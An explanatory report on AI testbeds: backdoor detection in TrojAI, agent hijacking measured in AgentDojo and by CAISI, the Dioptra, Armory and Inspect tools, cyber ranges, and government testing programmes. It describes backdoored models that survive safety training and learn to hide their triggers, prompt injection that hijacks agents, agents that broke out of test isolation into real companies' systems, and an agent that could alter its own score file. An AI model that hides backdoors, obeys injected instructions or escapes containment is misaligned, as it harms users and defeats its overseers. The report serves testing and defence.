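The new score is also limited, because it measures only how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones. A detector that gave every clean model 0.2 and every backdoored one 0.3 would get a perfect 1, but a buyer checking a single model wouldn't know whether a result of 0.25 meant it was backdoored.

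Backdoors are presumably also much rarer on the market than in the test. If 10 of 1,000 models on offer have one, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the clean models will flag 9 backdoored models and 99 clean ones. False alarms were a persistent problem in TrojAI, partly because clean models can have "natural" backdoors. For example, a model trained on images in which cows mostly stand on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector can wrongly flag this as a planted backdoor.

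#### How far the results carry

The perfect score on language models is the most surprising number in the table. It comes from only 12 models, but it was probably not luck. The Purdue team built one of the detectors with a perfect score. It also tested that detector on 125 other language models, most of which the team had prepared itself, and the average ROC-AUC was 0.98.

However, the backdoors in that round were strong, because NIST accepted a backdoored model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Testers later ran the best detectors from four teams, all with a perfect score, on 12 models whose triggers worked less often. The results varied widely, and in the worst case the detector did about as well as guessing. These weaker backdoors were not designed to evade detection, so a determined attacker could presumably evade it at least as well.

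The same experiment in a question-answering round had a milder result. Most detectors did almost as well on the weaker backdoors, with a median loss of less than 0.05. So a detector's score on one kind of backdoor sometimes carries over to another, but nobody can tell beforehand whether it will.

Detectors also had trouble with models from other rounds. One team's detector did well on the traffic-sign models of December 2020 but poorly on those from the rounds before and after, although the task was the same. Another team's detectors, however, carried over better with each round. Every team had to do a lot of extra work to move from images to text.

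Combining detectors from several teams helped in some rounds. On the December 2020 models that NIST had held back, the best combination had a cross-entropy of 0.171, compared with 0.293 for the best single detector. In the question-answering round of September 2021, one combination scored 0.334 on the test models but 0.701 on the held-back ones, slightly worse than always giving a probability of 0.5.

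The programme later turned to repair. A method that removes a backdoor may also damage the model, so NIST multiplied two fractions to get a score it calls fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of the model's accuracy kept)

If a trigger worked 95% of the time before the repair and 19% afterwards, the repair removed 76 of the 95 points, and the first factor is 0.8. If accuracy fell from 90% to 81%, the second factor is 81/90, or 0.9, and fidelity is the product of the two, 0.72. On a leaderboard for language models that Reese and colleagues reproduce, the best method reached a fidelity of 0.52. They call complete removal an unsolved problem, so a buyer can't be sure that a repaired model is clean.

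They conclude that the older detection methods are obsolete for language models because there are so many possible inputs and new triggers, such as an abstract topic instead of a fixed phrase, are so subtle. The perfect score is consistent with this conclusion because the winning detectors were tested on fixed phrases in fairly small models. The programme ended without testing larger models, reasoning models or agents.

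Developers also cannot rely on training to remove backdoors that testers miss. Reese and colleagues cite experiments in which language models kept their backdoors through standard safety training. Training the models on attacks sometimes taught them to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour better.

### Hijacked agents

In agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email, file or website that an AI agent reads, and the agent carries them out as if they came from its user. The weakness is basic to current designs, which usually combine the developer's instructions and outside data into a single input.

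AgentDojo, a software testbed from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, measures how well agents resist hijacking. It simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack, each with tools the agent can use. A test item pairs a legitimate task from the user with a malicious task hidden in the data. The hijacking counts as successful if the agent completes the malicious task, so testers don't have to judge the quality of the agent's answer. According to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a guide to running the test, the testbed also measures whether the agent can still do useful work, so an agent can't rank highest by doing nothing.

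NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used AgentDojo to test agents built with the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models that resisted hijacking best. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded in 11% of cases, according to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then had people design new attacks for this model, and the strongest of these succeeded in 81% of cases.

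The comparison is fair because the team developed its attacks on some of the office tasks and measured them on others. The attacks also worked in the other three settings, which they were not designed for. The first figure made the agent look about seven times safer than it was. The exact numbers matter less now because newer models have long since replaced this one.

CAISI also found that an average can hide the most important results. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five malicious tasks, but the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and their success rates differed widely. Attacks often got the agent to run a malicious program, which would do great damage. Large-scale file theft rarely succeeded, but it would be serious enough to need attention anyway.

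Trying each attack only once also makes an agent look safer than it is, because its responses vary. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Some attacks must still have had almost no chance of working, because if every attack had even a 10% chance on each attempt, about 93% would have succeeded at least once, rather than 80%. The agent therefore resisted those particular attacks fairly dependably.

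CAISI's staff spent several days improving the AgentDojo tests, including by fixing bugs in the scenarios. They also added malicious tasks for serious dangers the tests had not covered, and often got the agent to carry them out.

About a year later, CAISI and its partners analysed a public competition in which more than 400 people tried to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports over 250,000 attempts, an average of about 19,000 per model, and at least one success against every model. With that many attempts, a model could be hijacked at least once and still resist nearly every attack. The models differed sharply, and the more capable ones were not uniformly safer.

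Afterwards the researchers tried attacks from the competition on other models. Attacks that had worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A testing body with a limited budget should therefore have its attackers concentrate on the most resistant models it can get.

### What a fixed list of attacks is good for

Adaptive testing is expensive because it needs skilled people. It is also hard to repeat, because two teams may get different results for the same system if one is more skilled. A fixed list of attacks is useful because it can run overnight and give the next tester roughly the same result.

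In regression testing, developers check that a change to a system hasn't brought back an old fault. They keep a list of every attack that has worked and run all of them against each new version. This suits AI well, because retraining can undo a repair without anybody noticing. Regression testing can also confirm progress. The Claude model that CAISI tested resisted the older attacks significantly better than its predecessor did, which was a real improvement even though new attacks still worked.

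Fixed attacks also allow comparisons, since every system faces the same ones. But the comparison is only fair if the attacks weren't developed mainly against one of the systems being compared. CAISI developed its new attacks against Claude, so a 50% success rate on a rival model would not have shown that the rival was safer than Claude. A set of attacks developed against many models, like the one from the competition, is less biased.

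Finally, a fixed list of attacks can serve as a minimum requirement. If a system fails against published attacks, anyone who downloads them can exploit it, so a buyer can reject it without paying for further tests. A system that passes should then be tested by people who will try to break it. If an agency publishes the result, it should state which attacks were used, the version of the system, the number of attempts and what the attackers knew. For example, if AgentDojo's older attacks succeed against an agent 11% of the time, the agency should report the figure as the success rate of those attacks, so that buyers are less likely to read it as the chance of being hacked.

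## What is a testbed made of, and how is a test run on it?

A testbed for AI needs an interface to the system under test, stores of data and models, a library of attacks and defences, scoring code, isolation from the outside world, and a record of each test. Without that record, an agency cannot report which attacks it used, on which version of the system, or how many times. A testbed needs these parts whether it is a laboratory with a robot in it or a program on a single computer.

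### The parts

The interface passes inputs to the system and collects its outputs. Suppose one company's road-sign classifier expects colour values between 0 and 255, and another's expects values between 0 and 1. Without a common interface, testers have to write separate code for each product, and a mistake in the conversion can turn every photograph almost black and make a good classifier score badly. The interface also limits which tests are possible. An attack that uses the gradient needs access to the inside of the network, so testers can't run it directly on a product that returns only labels.

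The stores hold the exact photographs and trained model that the testers used. If testers instead downloaded both afresh for every test and the score dropped by two points, they could not tell whether the vendor had retrained the model or someone had corrected a few hundred labels in the dataset.

A shared library of attacks saves testers from writing their own versions of published methods. Those versions can easily contain mistakes, and a broken attack makes a defence look strong, as Athalye and colleagues showed. But a single bug in a shared library can make every defence tested with it look stronger than it is.

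Small choices in the scoring code change the result. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 photographs correctly, and an attack reduces that to 20. One team may report that the attack succeeded on 60 of the 80 photographs originally labeled correctly, or 75%. Another may count all the wrong labels and report 80%. Both figures are defensible, but a buyer who compares them will think that the attacks differed.

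The record covers every version and setting, and a gap in it can make good measurements useless. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose testers measured its grip force throughout a test but lost the sensor's calibration file. Without it, the measurements may not be enough to show that the robot touched things gently.

Two laboratories can repeat each other's tests more easily if they write the settings in a common format. In *On Extending the Automatic Test Markup Language (ATML) for Machine Learning*, Cody, Li and Beling (2024) tried a format that electronics testers already use. One of their sample descriptions identifies a dataset, sets the largest change an attacker may make at 0.1, and requires the model to classify at least 70% of the altered inputs correctly. They conclude that the format may need only minor extensions.

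That is probably too optimistic. Their sample for a voltmeter gives its limits in volts, but the 0.1 has no unit. A change of 0.1 is about 25 steps on the usual scale of 256 if colour values run from 0 to 1, but only a tenth of a step if they run from 0 to 255, in which case the attack does practically nothing. The format also lets each laboratory decide how to carry out the test, so two laboratories could follow the same description and get different results.

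Isolation prevents the test from damaging anything outside it and anything outside from interfering with the test. Singh and colleagues add that the system under test may corrupt the equipment or the evidence. An image classifier has almost no way to do this, but an agent that can edit files might change the file that contains its score.

### An experiment in Dioptra

NIST developed Dioptra, its free testing software, because attacks and defences can be combined in so many ways. Ten attacks, ten defences, five models and four datasets give 2,000 combinations, and *Motivation*, a page of the software's documentation, explains that this variety makes it hard to evaluate a defence against everything it may face. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes a modular design, in which researchers can replace one part and keep the rest.

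Suppose testers want to know whether compressing photographs protects a road-sign classifier. The idea is that JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller by discarding fine detail, may also discard an attacker's changes. It is a popular defence to start with, and HEART's *DoD Tutorial*, a guide to another testing tool, tries it first on a model that detects objects in pictures from drones. NIST's *Workflow Architecture* describes five steps for any experiment, which in this case would go as follows:

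1. The testers write Python functions for the separate tasks, such as loading the photographs, loading the classifier, altering the photographs, compressing them and computing the accuracy.
2. They register these functions in a plugin, which is a collection of such files, and declare what type of input and output each function has. Dioptra can then catch a mistake such as passing photographs to a function that expects a model.
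3. They define an entrypoint, a reusable workflow that puts the functions in order and lists the settings that may vary. Here these would include the size of the attacker's changes and the strength of the compression.
4. They create an experiment, which groups related runs, and attach the entrypoint to it.
5. They choose the settings and start a job, which is a single run. The job waits in a queue until a worker, a program with the necessary software and computing power, carries it out.

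A job can save its output to disk as "artifacts" for later jobs to load. One job might train the classifier and save it. Another might load the classifier, alter the photographs to fool it, and save the altered versions. Testers who already have a trained classifier can skip the training.

The testers then change one part at a time. These results are invented:

| Job | Photographs | Compression | Accuracy |
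|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean | No | 95% |
| 2 | Altered | No | 20% |
| 3 | Clean | Yes | 93% |
| 4 | Altered | Yes | 60% |

Jobs 2 and 4 differ only in the compression, so the compression must account for the gain of 40 percentage points. In job 3, compression caused a loss of 2 points on clean photographs, which the testers would have missed if they had run only the jobs with an attack.

The gain is misleading, however, if job 4 loaded the altered photographs that job 2 had saved. An adaptive attack would use changes that survive compression, and accuracy might fall back to 25%. To find out, the testers need to run a fifth job with a new attack, and someone has to write the function for it. Because the modular design makes parts easy to replace, testers can easily end up testing a new defence only against an old attack.

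Dioptra keeps the record automatically. NIST's *Dioptra Components* defines a snapshot as a specific version of a resource, such as a plugin, an entrypoint or an artifact.

Anyone who repeats job 4 a year later can therefore load the same code, photographs and settings. A NIST spokesperson told SC Media that tracking the origin of every element of an experiment was new in the July 2024 release. PyPI's *recent updates for dioptra-platform* lists a later version, 1.1.0, in February 2026.

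The record is incomplete when a vendor offers its model only over the internet. Dioptra can save the requests and answers but not the model, which the vendor may replace at any time.

NIST's catalogue entry, *Dioptra Test Platform*, lists the software's expected users as developers, buyers, auditors and groups that attack a model in a controlled environment. In 2024 the entry described access controls as coming "soon". The documentation still lists only one user group, which is public. A laboratory that wants to hide its test photographs from a vendor should therefore probably run a separate copy of Dioptra.

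### Armory and Inspect

Dioptra lets its users choose the tests, so two laboratories that use it can produce results that can't be compared. Armory fixes much more in advance. It came out of GARD, a programme at the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, on deceptive attacks against AI. The user writes one configuration file, and Armory runs the whole evaluation in a container, a package that holds a program together with the software it needs. According to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, which reproduces the project's own description, Armory then removes the container and leaves the results in a folder.

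Each scenario in Armory's *Scenarios* specifies a dataset, what the attacker wants and can do, and how to score the result. Most also come with a standard model, attack and defence. In one scenario, the attacker puts a patch with a printed pattern into a scene to make an object detector report something that isn't there. An older dataset for such attacks contains photographs of patches that researchers had already printed, so the attacker can't adapt them to a new defence. The newer dataset has more than 1,000 photographs with green screens in them, along with data on the lighting. The attacker can design a new patch for each defence without printing and photographing it, because software inserts the patch so that it looks much as a printed one would.

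Armory also includes baselines for judging defences. In its poisoning scenarios, a defence tries to filter the poisoned examples out of the training data. The standard defences include a "random filter", which discards examples by chance, and a "perfect filter", which discards exactly the poisoned ones. A new defence that does no better than the random filter is worthless, even if its score looks good by itself.

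Fixed tests like these scenarios need upkeep. They cover image, video and speech models, and the latest updates listed on the page are from 2022. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024 and that the Defense Department's AI office had received some of its tools. A notice on the original Armory now restricts it to GARD's own researchers and directs everyone else to a successor, armory-library.

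In an article from DARPA (2021), Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, compared its openness with that of cryptography, where technology improved because people could "take a run at things". The comparison holds for the attacks and scoring code, since outsiders can find mistakes in them, but it is weaker for the test data, since a developer can train a classifier on published photographs.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, built *Inspect*, a framework for testing language models and agents. It supports multi-turn conversations, tool use, and grading by another model. A test in Inspect, called a task, has three parts: a dataset, a solver, and a scorer. For the contract summariser, the dataset would contain contracts and a rubric for each. The solver would give each contract to the model and manage any further steps, such as letting it look up a legal term. The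 scorer would apply the rubric to the summary.

The solver needs as much attention as the model. A model allowed to check its summary against the contract will probably leave out fewer clauses than the same model given a single attempt, so two laboratories that use different solvers are in effect testing different systems. Inspect also has a log viewer, which helps testers notice when a model failed only because a tool was broken. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Inspect includes more than 200 ready-made evaluations, so testers can often start from an existing one.

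### What agents add

A test of an agent continues through many actions, whereas a test of a classifier ends when it returns a label. Suppose a user asks an office assistant to move Thursday's budget meeting to Friday and tell everyone who is coming. The testbed needs a calendar, a mailbox, and tools the agent can use to read and change them. These services can be simple imitations, like those in AgentDojo, if they respond as real ones would. If the imitation calendar accepts two meetings in the same room at the same time, the agent never has to deal with a refused booking.

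Testers also have to restore the calendar and mailbox before every run. Otherwise, the second run starts with the meeting already on Friday, and an agent that does almost nothing may pass.

Testers usually score such a task by its final state. A program checks whether the meeting is on Friday and whether the right people have received a message. The route the agent takes doesn't affect the score. But if the program checked only the budget meeting, an agent that deleted the rest of the calendar would pass, so the program should also check that nothing else has changed. Some harm leaves no trace in the final state. An agent might read the chief executive's private letters while looking for the guest list, and only a log of its actions would show that.

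On long tasks, the final state is less informative because an agent that fails at the last step gets the same score as one that fails at the first. Testers can therefore also count the intermediate steps the agent completes.

### A simulated network with 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute does this in "The Last Ones", a cyber range, which is a closed network for practising attack and defence. The agent is the attacker, and the test measures how well it can attack rather than how well it resists manipulation. According to The Decoder, the agent starts without any passwords in a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections, and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine. The institute divides the attack into 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

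Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, so the seven unfinished ones must have averaged about 18. In later tests, the UK AI Security Institute found that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

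With ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 could easily be luck, though the success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement is real. The Institute warns that its estimates can change considerably with later versions of the same model, so a record that gives only the name "Mythos Preview" would be too vague. The Institute also plots the number of completed steps against the amount of text the model processed, because a model allowed to process more text can keep trying for longer.

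Small improvements can have large effects in a task of this length. Suppose an agent has the same chance p of success at every step, and a single failure ends the attempt. Its chance of finishing is then

p<sup>32</sup>

which is about 30% if p is 96.3% and about 60% if p is 98.4%. Real agents can often retry a step, and some steps are much harder than others, so the formula is only a rough guide. It does explain why completion rates can rise quickly when a model becomes only slightly more dependable.

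The result applies to real companies only to the extent that their networks resemble the simulation. A large company has thousands of machines, and its staff may notice and lock out an intruder. Testers can add more machines and simulate the staff, but each addition makes the range more expensive to build and to restore between runs.

### When the isolation failed

A test like this encourages an agent to break into computers, so the testers depend on the boundary around the simulated network to keep the agent out of real systems. During tests in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic's agents broke into those of three organisations.

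A testbed needs internal boundaries as well as an outer one. If agents in different runs can exchange messages, testers can't treat the results of those runs as independent measurements. The scoring code should also run where the agents can't reach it. Each boundary needs an alarm that alerts testers as soon as an agent crosses it, so they can stop the run.

A misconfigured boundary can easily go unnoticed because the test still runs and produces scores, so testers should check the boundary before every run. They can have a harmless program inside the testbed try to contact a server they own, and no message should arrive. This is a known-answer test, and unlike most tests of AI, it has a clear specification. It checks only the routes the testers thought of, so they also need people who try to find others.

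### Realism and containment

The simplest way to contain an agent is to disconnect the testbed from the internet. But many agents normally search the web and download software, so they may do worse in an offline test than in real use, and a low score for dangerous skills could be falsely reassuring. Testers can put copies of selected websites and software inside the boundary, which is safer than a live connection, but the copies go out of date and testers must guess what the agent will look for. A filtered connection to the real internet is more realistic, but every site the filter allows is a possible way out.

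Whether to use a copy or a live connection depends on the purpose of the test. An assistant that moves meetings can be tested in a simulated office, and a live connection would add little. A test of hacking skills gains more from realism, but an escape would also do more damage. Copies are therefore usually better for such tests, even if they make the agent look somewhat less capable, and the published result should mention the restriction.

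Machines that move things present the same problem. Singh and colleagues imagine a robot arm that passes many simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact with a real object. The simulation had made the gripper too perfect and left out the small irregularities of a real clock. Testing the finished robot among people would reveal such faults but might injure someone.

A partly real testbed is often a good compromise. Singh and colleagues describe any such testbed by eight components, and illustrate them with a warehouse robot:

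| Component | In the test of the robot |
|---|---|
| System under test | The software that controls the robot |
| Environment | A simulated warehouse, with a real gripper that handles a contained load |
| Boundary | A separate network and a guarded work area |
| Inputs | Positions of objects, and delays that the testers add |
| Monitors | Measurements of force, and the times of commands |
| Interventions | A safety relay that trips if contact exceeds the limit |
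| Evidence | The measurements, the software version and the gripper's calibration |
| Residual risk | Contact with people, and combinations of delays that nobody tried |

The real gripper exposes faults that would not appear with a simulated one, while the guarded area and the relay limit the damage. Because no people enter the work area, the test can't show how the robot behaves when it touches a person (last row).

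Singh and colleagues propose a rule for judging whether such evidence is enough to deploy a system: a claim can be no stronger than the weakest kind of evidence it needs. Excellent measurements of force would not make up for the missing evidence about people if the robot will work beside them, but that evidence matters much less if the robot will work behind a fence. The rule is a sensible way to keep strong results from hiding a serious gap, but it works only if someone independent of the vendor decides which evidence the claim needs.

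## Which public testbeds operate today, and what do their results count for?

Several governments now run AI testbeds, most of which test only what a developer or buyer chooses to submit. They produce measurements, comparisons and advice, but a good result seldom leads to official recognition of the kind vendors get when NIST validates a hash function.

### Sealed data at NIST

The newest American facility, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), comes closest to the idea of shared test vectors. NIST (2026) announced it on 27 July, and its Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs the programme on sequestered data, which developers never see and so can't use for training. The first three tasks come from quantum science, genomics and public safety, and all involve vision-language models, which take images and text together.

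Participants can provide data or models. A data provider submits an original dataset that is unavailable to anyone else, along with a task to perform on it, and receives measurements of how well leading models do. For example, a genomics laboratory could submit images from its own instruments and find out which model analyzes them best before paying for one. A model provider submits a model and receives its scores on each dataset and a comparison with other models. Participation is voluntary and open to anyone who accepts NIST's agreement and rules.

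NIST can make tests for hash functions by itself, but it needs the data providers for these tests because no program can generate new genomics images with labels that are certain to be right. The tests will therefore cover whatever fields people volunteer data for. If no water company submits a dataset, AITE will produce no evidence about models for water companies, however much damage a failure there would do. NIST says it will add tasks over time.

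### Mjölnir and the Energy Department's other testbeds

Mjölnir is the Energy Department's testbed for attacking uploaded models. The department's cybersecurity office developed it with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and launched it in April 2026. Utilities, grid operators, vendors, national laboratories and research organisations can use it, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. According to ExecutiveGov, it measures how likely a model is to behave wrongly or unsafely, to expose sensitive data, or to perform worse when something fails or an attacker has broken in.

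Users can compare models' results to see which is more robust and by how much. If the testbed's attacks spoil 10% of one program's electricity demand forecasts and 30% of another's, a utility choosing between the programs has a good reason to prefer the first, though the margin might not hold against adaptive attacks. Testing an uploaded model also doesn't show whether an operator in the control room would notice an absurd forecast and ignore it.

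Use of Mjölnir is voluntary. The department offers the results to help people decide what to deploy, but a utility can still install the weaker program.

The Department of Energy has older facilities that it also calls AI testbeds. Seven national laboratories have dedicated ones, according to the department's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE*, but these are mainly new computing systems, from single processors to machines with hundreds of nodes, on which researchers try out chips and software. Staff also use them to attack AI models and look for weaknesses. Some hold classified data, which few universities or companies could host. Outside researchers can use some testbeds through the laboratory that owns them, while others are open only to partners in joint projects. The TEST AI Act would let NIST borrow resources of this sort.

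### CAISSI, formerly CAISI

CAISI, the NIST center that measured how easily attackers could hijack AI agents, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The name changed after President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the order for now defines the new term to cover the same technologies as the old one, so the new name doesn't mean that the center tests a different kind of system.

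NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, above all in hacking and in biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign systems for weaknesses and backdoors.

In May 2026 the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it since the Biden administration. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that evaluators can see what a model could do for someone who got around its refusals. The developers can use the findings to improve their products. Other agencies can send evaluators and arrange tests in classified facilities.

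NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but does not list the models or give the findings. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, mentions another CAISI project, with the non-profit OpenMined, on ways to evaluate AI while keeping data confidential. If it succeeds, CAISI might be able to test with data that owners would otherwise keep private.

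#### What a published assessment contains

The center publishes some of its results, including a report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai had released the model's weights, so the center downloaded them and ran the model on its own cloud servers without needing an agreement with the company.

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the best open-weight model at its release, but put its overall ability level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. The center used both public benchmarks and private ones of its own. These are some of the scores, in percent:

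| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | Fix reported faults in software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (private) | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (public) | Turn a known flaw into an attack | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 gets 86% of Opus 4.8's score on the public software benchmark but only 69% on the private one. Z.ai may have trained the model on material that resembled the public tasks. But rewriting a program is also different work from fixing one, so these two rows can't establish the cause of the gap.

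The center combines many benchmarks into one scale using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. Each 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model rated 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves it about 91% of the time.

GLM-5.2's security results were mixed. For each situation, the center selected the most effective of 31 public hijacking attacks and tested it on separate cases. GLM-5.2 resisted all of them. When an automated system then searched for new attacks on each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building an attack step by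 step with no malicious purpose stated.

A buyer who read only the refusal rate would greatly underestimate how useful the model is to a hacker.

#### Who sees the results

Such reports have become rare. Testing continued, but in June 2026 White House officials told the center to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to people quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. While the order was still in preparation, officials had told the center to take down the announcement of the May agreements.

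The halt was partial. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on 17 July, so the administration may have made an exception for a Chinese model. A recent NIST news list also includes guidance from the renamed center on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. But Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that by November the center had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. Buyers can still get advice from the center but can't count on it for results.

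The center's position in the government is also unsettled. Three people have led it since April. The first, a former Anthropic researcher, had to leave within days. The second, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman became acting director, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, as CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

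Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House could alter or tone down the center's findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but a published score is useful to outsiders only if they believe the center would also have published a bad one, and more money wouldn't give them that confidence.

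#### Tests for federal agencies

Since March 2026 the center has also worked on government purchasing with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government and runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try out AI models. According to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, the center will help GSA evaluate models, choose and interpret benchmarks, and test systems in real federal work. The two also plan guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

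This is close to the testing that Huang proposed in 2022, but with fewer guarantees. GSA did not answer FedScoop's questions about its current methods, its scoring rules or whether it would publish the assessments. If GSA doesn't publish them, a city government that wants the same product will have to assess it from scratch.

The center can also add tests through partnerships with companies. Scale AI, which builds tests for businesses and governments, published the first benchmark from its partnership with the center, DualChem, in October 2026. Experts wrote and reviewed 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and Scale tested about 30 models on them. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the models were right about half the time, and the best model about 67% of the time. Models usually answered a question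 even when they identified a possible harmful use.

A high score here would please a chemist but worry a security agency, so the score can't be a pass mark. Scale says the government should interpret the results and decide how to respond. That division is sensible, but Scale would like to build more such tests for the government, so it has a commercial interest in more testing.

### A secret test for hacking skills

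On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order behind the June halt. The order also gave agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for the hacking abilities of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The NSA administers the benchmarks.

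The order told the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to design a voluntary framework for covered models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Developers can also work with the government to choose those partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early. Senator Warner's bill would make a similar period of access compulsory.

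According to an official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House finished the testing framework by its deadline at the start of August. Little about it is public. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for information and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but that the administration then declined to hand over key documents.

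Secrecy is easier to defend for these benchmarks than for most tests, because a published list of hacking tasks would help developers train for the test and might teach attackers something. But the government could describe the procedure, the number of models it has tested and what happens after a bad result without revealing the tasks. Currently, an electricity company can't use the framework to judge a product unless someone chooses to tell it the result.

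The order requires no licence, permit or clearance before release, as Mitchell (2026) points out in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), still sees mandatory implications, although the order is formally voluntary. That seems right in practice, because once classified benchmarks and a review period exist, a company that refuses to take part may have to explain itself to federal customers. A later law could also make the same review compulsory with few changes.

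### Outside the United States

The UK AI Security Institute does much the same work as CAISSI and has about eight times the budget, according to Associated Press figures. It is part of the government's science and technology department and tests models before and after release with the developers' cooperation. It keeps many of its tests private but publishes some results, such as how many steps models completed in its simulated company network. It is not a regulator and doesn't declare models safe.

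The European Union's Testing and Experimentation Facilities, which began work in 2023, are networks of physical test sites for manufacturing, health care, farming and food, and cities. Each network has sites in several countries, and the EU and national governments share the cost. The facilities accept robots, devices and software that are nearly ready for sale. For example, the maker of a weeding robot can try it in real fields, and the maker of a diagnostic program can try it with a hospital. The customer chooses the service and gets the results. These results are better evidence about a particular use than a general benchmark can give, but nobody can compare the reports of two customers who chose different services.

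Singapore's media and technology regulator launched AI Verify in 2022 as a software kit with a checklist. It requires no test facility. A company runs the software on its own computers, so it doesn't have to give the government its model or data. The software tests fairness, robustness and how well people can explain the system's outputs, while the checklist covers how the company manages the system. The company gets a report it can show to customers. A companion tool, Project Moonshot, tests language models.

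AI Verify is cheap and protects trade secrets, but the company selects the data for its own test and can choose not to publish a bad report. Singapore doesn't treat a report as a guarantee that the system is safe or unbiased.

### A certificate and a test report

Cryptography shows how much more an official result can be worth. Federal agencies have to use validated products when they protect sensitive data with cryptography, so a vendor that fails the tests loses those customers. The two kinds of result differ in several ways:

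| | Cryptographic validation | AI test report |
|---|---|---|
| What it applies to | A named implementation on a named processor and operating system | A model in one configuration |
| Standard for a right output | A published specification | Rules that the testers chose |
| Result | Pass or fail | Scores with margins of error |
| Official effect | Federal agencies may use the product | Usually none |

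A report on an AI test can state precisely what was tested. CAISI recorded that it tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2, apparently the one Z.ai serves to users, on three types of processor with the settings Z.ai recommended. It reproduced two of Z.ai's own results to check its set-up for mistakes. Such details can affect the results. The mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a special instruction from Z.ai about the format of answers.

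Even a careful test record may not describe the product a customer gets. CAISI warned that tests through Z.ai's own online service might give different results, especially on security. CAISI also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure ability, then switched them back on to measure security. A single certificate for "Opus 4.8" would not show that the two results came from different configurations. When a vendor updates a model behind an online service, customers may not know that the old report no longer applies.

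### Standards for testing AI

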